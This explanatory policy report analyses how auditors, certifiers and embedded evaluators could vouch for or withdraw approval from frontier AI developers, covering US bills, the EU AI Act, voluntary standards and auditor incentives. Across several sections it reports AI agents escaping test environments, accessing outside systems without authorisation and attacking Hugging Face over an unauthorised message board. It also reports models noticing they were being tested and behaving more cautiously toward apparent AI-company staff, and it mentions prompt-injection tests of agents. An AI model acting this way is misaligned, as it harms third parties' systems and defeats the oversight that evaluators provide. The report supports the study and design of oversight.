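A developer can pass a compliance audit by perfectly following a weak framework. The IVO, by contrast, has to judge whether the framework and the developer's other measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't read the final version first and press for changes.

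The bill is also much firmer than SB 813 about bad auditors. It lists six findings that would require the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's licence:

- Its approved plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified don't achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
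- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

Under an exception to the fourth finding, the IVO keeps its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the model fell short only because the developer didn't make that correction. This would change the certifier's calculation (p × S > F + L + M), because an IVO would risk its whole business by keeping quiet to please a client and would protect it by reporting honestly. No other law covered here gives auditors as direct a reason to report problems.

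But the threat may be hard to carry out. Experts could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of catastrophe, so officials might struggle to prove the fourth finding before a disaster. If only one or two organisations had licences, revoking a licence could also leave the largest developers without an assessor. ACICS survived for years partly because so many colleges depended on it.

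The developer's own losses would come from the government. It could face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the bill's transparency and audit rules, with each day counted separately. Before developing or operating a frontier model, it would need to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This requirement depends on paperwork about ownership and contacts rather than on the audit, though it is a little like a licence. According to BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO's report might prompt such an order, but the Secretary would decide.

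Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter rule in June 2026. In an essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he argued that frontier models should be tested and audited, as aeroplanes are, and that the authorities should block or reverse the release of any model that fails. His rule would come much closer to letting someone withdraw approval.

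Neither federal text is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### The EU's certificates

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the only law here with certificates in the full sense. It uses "notified bodies", the private certifiers that European governments already approve to check medical devices, machinery and other products. TÜV Rheinland was acting as one when it certified PIP's breast implants.

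Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, a notified body that finds an AI system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons and act in proportion to the failure, and the provider can appeal. Certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. A provider that needs a certificate and loses it can no longer lawfully sell the system in the EU, so withdrawal is far more serious than losing an ISO 9001 certificate.

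But few AI systems need such a certificate. The act puts stricter rules on "high-risk" systems, including those employers use to choose staff and banks use to judge borrowers. Most providers of these systems check their own compliance, so there is no outside certificate to withdraw. Notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems, such as face recognition, when the provider hasn't fully applied official European standards. They also assess AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices.

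In 2026 the EU postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It is therefore too early to measure how often notified bodies withdraw AI certificates. The act copies a weakness from the older product rules by letting the provider choose and pay the notified body.

The European Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have had to document these models since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict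 a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

An outside expert can therefore supply the evidence for removing a frontier model from the European market, but only the Commission can order the removal. This avoids relying on a certifier that fears losing its client, but it leaves one public body solely responsible for acting against some of the world's richest companies.

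### New York City's hiring audits

Most of these laws are too new to have an enforcement record, but New York City has enforced its AI audit law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. The law covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

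The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose it selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 70 of 200 women (35%). The "impact ratio" for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70. Federal employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 has no pass mark. The employer can publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool as long as the audit is no more than a year old, although it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

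Few employers appear to have published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or outweighs other factors, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. An employer with a poor result also has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, since a published ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case.

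Interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked under the law point to the same weakness. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) concluded from them that the law had failed to create an effective audit regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers settled those questions among themselves.

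The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mostly on complaints and received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% went to the wrong place. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The gap was discovered only because a second inspector checked, as with the repeat inspections of American hospitals.

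Illinois will probably avoid some of these problems because its law covers a few very large companies with well-known models, and anyone can check their websites for an audit summary. But Illinois could repeat the city's other mistake if officials collect the reports and rarely question them.

### Are the standards ready?

Opponents of these laws argue that nobody yet knows how to audit AI well enough for the law to require it. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked a complete set of audit procedures, a framework for auditors' conduct, and enough resources for such complex work. The Chamber also objected to a draft of SB 813 that had a seven-member commission set standards, arguing that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport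 and every other use of AI.

The trade groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but New York City's experience supports part of their case. The city's audit duty had vague definitions, which left much to private interpretation, and it produced few public reports. Withdrawal needs even clearer standards than reporting, because a certifier has to show which requirement the client failed, while an auditor can describe a doubtful safety measure in a report and let readers judge it. A certifier that can't show this may lose in court, as the accreditor of City College of San Francisco did over its procedure.

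Immature standards are a weaker reason not to start at all. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, cited the same lack of standards as a reason to pass SB 813. Auditors are also unlikely to develop good methods without clients and access to models. California's final act is a compromise that drops the commission and requires the agency to draw on existing standards and consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

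The other main objection is that developers would face conflicting rules. TechNet, an industry association, raised this concern and pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. The concern is reasonable for the future, but frontier developers face little conflict so far. Only Illinois requires them to have an audit, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonised. SB 813 also requires the agency to accept audits prepared for similar rules elsewhere, where practicable.

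A federal law could override state audit laws. The Great American AI Act would restrict state legislation for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act would pre-empt some state rules on auditing. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the earlier draft. If Congress overrode the Illinois law before the federal licensing system was working, developers could face no audit duty for a time.

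### The laws side by side

| Law or bill, and its status | What the auditor examines | What the auditor issues | Who can withdraw what, and why | What the developer then loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, signed September 2026, rules due by January 2028 | Risks of an AI system, if the developer chooses | An assessment | The state can end an IVO's designation for poor work, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and similar failures | Nothing automatic, though its audit may carry less weight in court |
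| California AB 1405, signed September 2026, registration from January 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | A report to the client | The state can remove an auditor from the register for violating the law | Nothing automatic, but it needs another auditor for future audits |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | A yearly report, with a public summary | No approval to withdraw | Nothing automatic, though the state can seek fines for violations |
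| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Compliance and the adequacy of safety measures | Twice-yearly results for a federal center | The center can suspend or revoke an IVO's licence for breaking the act's rules | Its auditor, with possible enforcement for its own violations |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | Compliance, and for the largest developers the adequacy of safety measures | A yearly audit report, and an IVO report at least every six months | The Commerce Department must revoke an IVO's licence on any of six findings | Its auditor; a separate emergency order could suspend a model |
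| EU AI Act, some high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Whether the system meets the act's requirements | A certificate | The notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system no longer complies | The right to sell that system in the EU |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | Compliance and serious risks, when the Commission investigates | Evidence for the Commission, with no certificate | The Commission can order a model off the market | The EU market for that model, and possibly a fine |
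| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Differences in selection rates by sex and race | A bias audit, with a public summary | Nobody, though the audit expires after a year | The employer may not use the tool without a current audit |

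## What does a developer stand to lose under voluntary AI certificates and evaluations?

A frontier developer that fails a voluntary check may lose some customers or face bad publicity, but none of the schemes described here lets an assessor stop it from training or releasing a model. Under two of them, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, a certifier can withdraw a certificate it has issued. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators issue findings rather than certificates, so if they are dissatisfied, they can only publish criticism or leave.

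### A certificate for the company's procedures

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. To earn the certificate, a company must write an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls for those risks, and audit itself regularly. The standard does not limit a model's capabilities or require a model to pass any test.

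Suppose a developer's own procedures require it to check whether each new model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The certifier's auditors would ask whether staff did the check, who reviewed the result and what the company did about it, but they would not have to repeat the check. If the model was risky and senior managers followed every step of their procedure but released it anyway, the company might still conform to the standard. A buyer can therefore learn something about the developer's habits from the certificate, but very little about the model.

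Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an American audit firm, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. Google holds a certificate for its cloud business. No frontier developer is publicly known to have lost one, but this is weak evidence that they all deserve their certificates. If five developers had each held a certificate for two years, the chance of at least one loss would be about 20% at the loss rate for organic farms (2.1% a year) and about 2% at the rate for American colleges.

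The certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which also applies to ISO 9001 certification. They also follow ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which adds requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors must know about it. A dissatisfied certifier would therefore take the same steps as with ISO 9001, from recording a major nonconformity to suspending and withdrawing the certificate.

A dangerous incident does not necessarily start this process. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A certifier would ask whether the company had found and corrected the cause. A developer that investigates and discloses its incidents may do better in such an audit than one that never notices them. This is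 a sensible incentive, but it also means that a developer can keep its certificate after several such incidents.

If a developer did lose its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the damage would be commercial. Some business customers, especially in regulated industries, ask their suppliers for certificates, and a few might delay a contract or go to a rival. Most chatbot users have never heard of the standard. The Portuguese companies that lost ISO 9001 certificates did about as well as similar companies that kept them, and a developer whose models are among the best available probably has even less to fear.

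### Quarterly tests for AI agents

AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. It covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as handling refunds or updating records. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created the standard and links it to insurance for the agents. Testers try to make an agent leak private data, obey a malicious instruction hidden in a document, or give a customer a harmful or invented answer.

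AIUC now has a joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' body. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, the accountant's report on data protection, and includes quarterly retesting. Desai calls this "a promising step". She is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in such schemes succeeding.

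Frequent retesting is still an improvement for a product that changes as often as an AI agent. If a fault appears at a random time and the next test always catches it, the fault lasts six months on average with yearly tests and six weeks with quarterly ones. In the deterrence formula (d × w × V), more frequent testing raises d, the chance of detection. It doesn't change w, the chance that a client with a known fault loses its certificate. w depends on whether the client has a fixed deadline for correcting the fault and whether customers can see that it failed. Without a deadline, a certifier could keep retesting a client until it passed, as some New York garages did with marginal cars.

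The two parts of the joint offering also work differently when the assessor is dissatisfied. An accountant who finds serious weaknesses can give an unfavourable opinion in the SOC 2 report but has no status to take away, whereas the AIUC-1 certificate can end. A client could lose the certificate and still show customers the SOC 2 report. The SOC 2 part also has its own problems, since the AICPA has already warned its reviewers about firms whose reports on different clients were identical.

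Insurance could make a certifier stricter, because an insurer pays when it misjudges a client. Suppose an insurer charges a client $200,000 a year to cover losses of up to $5 million, and expects a full claim in 2% of years, for an expected cost of $100,000 a year. If a retest suggests that the true chance is 10%, the expected cost rises to $500,000, and the insurer would expect to lose $300,000 a year by keeping the client at the old price. An ordinary certifier would still earn its fee from that client.

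But an insurer can keep a risky client and triple the price to $600,000, and the client's customers may never learn of the increase. The $5 million limit also gives the insurer little financial reason to worry about the worst outcomes, because it would pay no more if an agent caused $500 million of damage than if it caused $5 million. Insurance therefore suits everyday failures of customer service agents better than the catastrophic risks that the frontier AI laws address.

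AIUC-1 affects frontier developers mostly through their customers. If a software company's agent keeps failing, the company may switch to another developer's model, and the original developer loses the sale.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down, and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to confirm that they had. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish what they found. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

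An evaluator with this access could see far more than a certifier's auditor who visits once a year, but it would have no certificate to withdraw. It could only tell people what it saw, so the terms of publication matter more than in ordinary certification. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question".

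Chiodo goes too far, because a report that explained how to steal a model or get round its safeguards would be dangerous. But "proprietary" covers a lot at a company where almost everything about training a model is a trade secret. Readers also cannot check whether a redacted passage was sensitive or just embarrassing. An evaluator could reduce this problem by marking every redaction and stating whether it agreed with the reason for it.

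Edwards also calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators who eat lunch with a company's staff every day may find it harder to criticise them. The research on supply-chain audits supports this worry, since auditors reported fewer violations at factories that a member of the audit team had visited before. However, Chiodo himself argues that auditors need access to people above all, and it is hard to see how they could get that access without spending time with those people.

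OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their work covers alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

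The projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the systems that control them. The team will look for such behaviour in training, in evaluations and in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and will study whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

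OpenAI's pilot gives outside evaluators less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts his offer of "employee level" access with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge. Apollo had also set a higher standard seven weeks earlier, arguing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that useful outside testing requires the same access as an employee. Its main example was an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That behaviour arose long before the final version of the model, which is often the only one outsiders get to test.

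Apollo did secure one useful right in return. It may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI kept Apollo's evaluators away from an important system, Apollo could tell readers that its report did not cover that system. For an assessor with no certificate to withdraw, this right is probably the next best thing, because it stops the company from presenting a narrow review as a general endorsement.

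A right to delay publication can still make a finding much less effective. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault three weeks before a model's release, and the company may hold back the report for 60 days. Customers would then use the model for more than five weeks before they could read about the fault. A delay makes sense when the company needs time to close a security hole, but it makes less sense when the fault is a reason not to release the model.

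Fixed terms also let a developer drop an evaluator without expelling it. If OpenAI disliked an evaluator's reports, it could let the project end on schedule and invite someone else. An evaluator that had lost confidence in OpenAI could also leave quietly when its term ended. Outsiders would have trouble telling either case from a pilot that had finished as planned, just as they cannot tell why a trade school let its accreditation lapse.

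### What evaluators have done so far

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research and development. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion. Readers could therefore compare METR's view before and after the changes. Most certifiers publish only the final result, so outsiders can't see what a client had to correct.

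An evaluator can also decline to give an opinion. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Apollo tested early versions and found that the model often said it was probably being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without a lot more work. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's documentation and released the model anyway. Apollo had found no severe misalignment, so Anthropic was not ignoring a warning. But a certifier that couldn't complete its audit would have had to refuse the certificate, whereas Anthropic's release did not depend on Apollo's opinion.

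Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be working for. The differences were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Embedded evaluators may look like such employees to the models, so they may see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

No evaluator seems to have stopped working with a frontier developer in public protest. The threat to leave is also hard to use more than once, because an evaluator that leaves loses its access, and the developer may replace it with one that complains less.

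How much published criticism hurts a developer depends on who reads it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. A harsh report that lowered that valuation by 1% would erase about $14 billion, far more than any fine in the American laws and bills covered earlier. But investors might ignore the report, or even take it as a sign that the company's models are powerful. There is too little experience to say which is more likely.

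### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is about one page long, plus signatures, and according to Mascellino it calls for four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use.
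- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

A dissatisfied auditor under the accord would therefore complain to the client's board. The directors could respond by delaying a release or firing a manager. But the four layers include no duty to publish anything or inform the government, and everyone who has to act on the complaint works for the company or sits on its board. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might be harder to ignore than an employee,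 but mainly if it can speak in public.

Desai criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore claim to have met the same commitment after very different checks. An evaluator could agree to a narrow scope, or review controls it had helped to design, and still issue a favourable report. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent quality reviews, which would also bring work to established firms like hers. But the gap she describes fits the four layers, whether or not her remedies are the right ones.

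Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and he considers this plausible. If the pilots do fulfill them, a few evaluators with limited access for a few weeks or months can count as the external check, because the accord sets no minimum.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they may be hired a month before the standards exist. Each company will write its own standards, so an auditor could approve a developer for meeting very low ones.

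A company that missed these dates would face no set penalty. The government announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees it, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). A developer that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might still get in trouble for deceiving the public, as TRUSTe did when it skipped the reviews it had promised, but hiring a lenient auditor would not be a lie.

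Several signatories describe the accord as a beginning, including Amodei, who called it "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Laws or regulations may eventually follow, according to its text. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security.

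Such a body could settle who counts as an auditor and what an audit has to cover, but developers might not fear it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care never expelled anyone, and its members cut their toxic emissions no faster than other companies did. The nuclear operators' institute had more influence because it could pass a bad assessment to a regulator that could shut a plant. The Super Intelligence Force cannot shut down a model, so an AI version of the institute would need to send its worst findings elsewhere, such as to the European Commission or the Illinois attorney general.

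## Would an auditor withdraw approval from a frontier AI developer?

An auditor that depends on a frontier developer for fees or access would probably keep vouching for the developer after finding a serious fault, unless it expected the fault to become public. Evaluators funded by donations have less reason to worry about money, but they still need the developer's permission to see its models. Few AI evaluators issue certificates, so "withdrawing approval" here includes giving an unfavourable opinion or refusing to give one.

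### A few auditors and even fewer clients

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a few hundred people work full-time on safety tests of frontier AI at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. It puts METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but it is part of the government.

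An auditor of frontier AI developers would have even fewer clients. If one auditor worked for all six companies that signed the White House accord, charged them equal fees and had no other income, each would supply about 17% of its revenue. Other professions commonly treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a threat to the firm's independence. Even an auditor with the whole market would therefore exceed that benchmark with every client. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors that also work outside frontier AI.

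Under the formula for a certifier's decision (p × S > F + L + M), withdrawal pays only if the expected cost of exposure exceeds the combined cost of losing the client, legal action and losing other clients. Suppose a hypothetical specialist firm audits five developers and expects $1 million of profit from each over the coming years. Its whole business is worth $5 million, which is the most it can lose in a scandal. Dropping one developer costs it $1 million in profit and $500,000 in expected legal costs, plus another $1 million if a second developer leaves in response.

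| Invented auditor | F | L | M | S | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist firm with five developers | $1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | $5 million | 50% |
| Large accounting firm, audit work only | $1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | $100 million | 2.5% |
| Large accounting firm that also sells the developer consulting | $20 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | $100 million | 21.5% |
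| Donor-funded nonprofit, for which F and M are the value of lost access | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $5 million | 30% |

The large firm has the strongest reason to be honest, as Strausz's model of certification would predict, but it loses most of that advantage if it sells the same client other services. It may also know less about AI than the specialist.

One benefit of the shortage of auditors is that a developer that dislikes a harsh auditor can't easily find another qualified one, which should lower M. But where audits are voluntary, the developer can go without one. Illinois will require the largest developers to be audited starting in 2028.

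Legal costs could matter more than in most industries, because a small nonprofit auditor might be sued by a company worth over a trillion dollars. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer suing over an honest audit after its share price falls. They warn that the threat of such lawsuits may lead auditors to refuse to examine the riskiest systems, and recommend a "safe harbor" that legally protects auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. A broad immunity would reduce S as well as L, because it would also protect careless auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the protection to be conditional, and want the developer, the auditor or both to be liable in every case.

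### Access as a form of payment

An AI evaluator that loses a developer as a client loses a fee, as a certifier does when it loses a factory, but it may also lose its only way to study that developer's unreleased models. It would then lose the research that attracts staff and donations. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models.

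The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes the Forum's member developers as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Testing an unfinished model too early can waste everyone's time, but the developer decides when the time is right, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason not to dispute that decision.

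Some evaluators depend less on access to developers. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, writes that being cut off by developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood has other research to do, and an organisation in that position can be blunt, though it may also see less of what developers do.

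### An inquiry that ran on the client's credits

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked for an outside inquiry, which two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood carried out. Their analysis was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

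The investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI and took no payment, according to their statement, quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But they used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave them. They spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The investigators warned that relying on OpenAI's models could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

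The credits seem a weak temptation as a gift. METR can't pay salaries with them, and they cost OpenAI much less than their list price. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI earned a 70% margin on computing. At that margin, $400,000 of credits would cost it about $120,000.

The bigger problem is that outside investigators depend on the company they are investigating. By early August, OpenAI had spent an estimated $4 million to $15 million on computing to search its own logs, at least ten times the value of the investigators' credits. An outside team that wants to check such a search needs the company's data, computers and perhaps models. If the model that reads the logs shares a blind spot with the model that wrote them, the investigators may miss the same things OpenAI missed. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent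 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's access terms extremely restrictive and wanted the level of access that the US transport safety board has after a plane crash.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports another such gift. An unnamed developer had given METR free credits, and attackers used a stolen METR access key to consume about $600,000 worth of them over three weeks.

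### Donors, shares and former colleagues

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says its donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds from Longview Philanthropy, and many others. It also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but acknowledges using "significant free tokens", meaning credits like those above.

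METR has also tightened its rules on donations. In an earlier forum post (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*), Elizabeth Barnes of METR listed donations from developers' employees among its conflicting incentives. METR was then open to such donations if they made up less than half its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. It now refuses any donation made by a frontier developer's employee or at an employee's direction.

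Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that such rules miss a larger pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at Longview, and now heads an evaluator called Guidelight. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists Dattani as an author and gives his affiliation as AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded charities that set up the oil industry's inspectors.

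Bak-Coleman applies METR's test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would trust it less. But Bak-Coleman doesn't identify any finding that an evaluator softened, and he says his point concerns structure and public trust rather than individual conduct. A donor who gives money because AI seems dangerous may also want harsher reports, even if those reports would lower the value of shares the donor owns.

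Auditors who own shares in the developer have a more direct conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in frontier developers. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, and former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly. The more serious the finding, the more money an auditor with shares could lose. Someone with $2 million in shares loses $20,000 if a critical report lowers the company's value by 1%, but $600,000 if withdrawing approval stops a major release and lowers it by 30%. Such an auditor might report small faults honestly but hesitate to report a serious one.

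### Reasons to expect more strictness

AI developers get far more public attention than a garment factory or a small college. The Hugging Face attack became a public relations crisis for OpenAI within weeks, and an auditor that had just praised its safeguards would have had to explain why. Such attention raises both p and S. But it follows visible incidents, and a developer can neglect its safety procedures for a long time without one. Outsiders also can't inspect an unreleased model themselves. Public attention should therefore matter a good deal after an incident, but less before one.

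Many evaluators are nonprofits that exist to reduce the risks of AI. Nonprofit status alone should make little difference, since the Joint Commission is also a nonprofit and rarely withdrew accreditation from dangerous hospitals. Donor funding should matter more, because it removes most of the fee from F. The Joint Commission got most of its income from the hospitals it inspected, whereas METR could lose every developer and keep its donors, at least for a while. But an evaluator's mission may also lead it to stay quiet to keep its place, if it believes its presence makes a developer safer.

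Some developers also ask for scrutiny, as OpenAI did after the attack. That is to their credit, but it should count least of the three, because a developer that invites an auditor usually expects to pass and can decline to invite the auditor again. Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent. The companies that most need an auditor willing to say no may never ask for one.

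### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the fullest plan for a better system. Its more than 40 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, organisations that could gain work from the plan, though not every contributor endorses every claim. The paper proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including unreleased models, computing hardware and decision-making, because a favourable report on one product is weak evidence about the rest of the company.

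The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident readers can be in an auditor's conclusion. A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Typical length and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, plus some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
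| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Parts of a model's internal workings, test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Hidden models, problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods, several sources of revenue and published terms |
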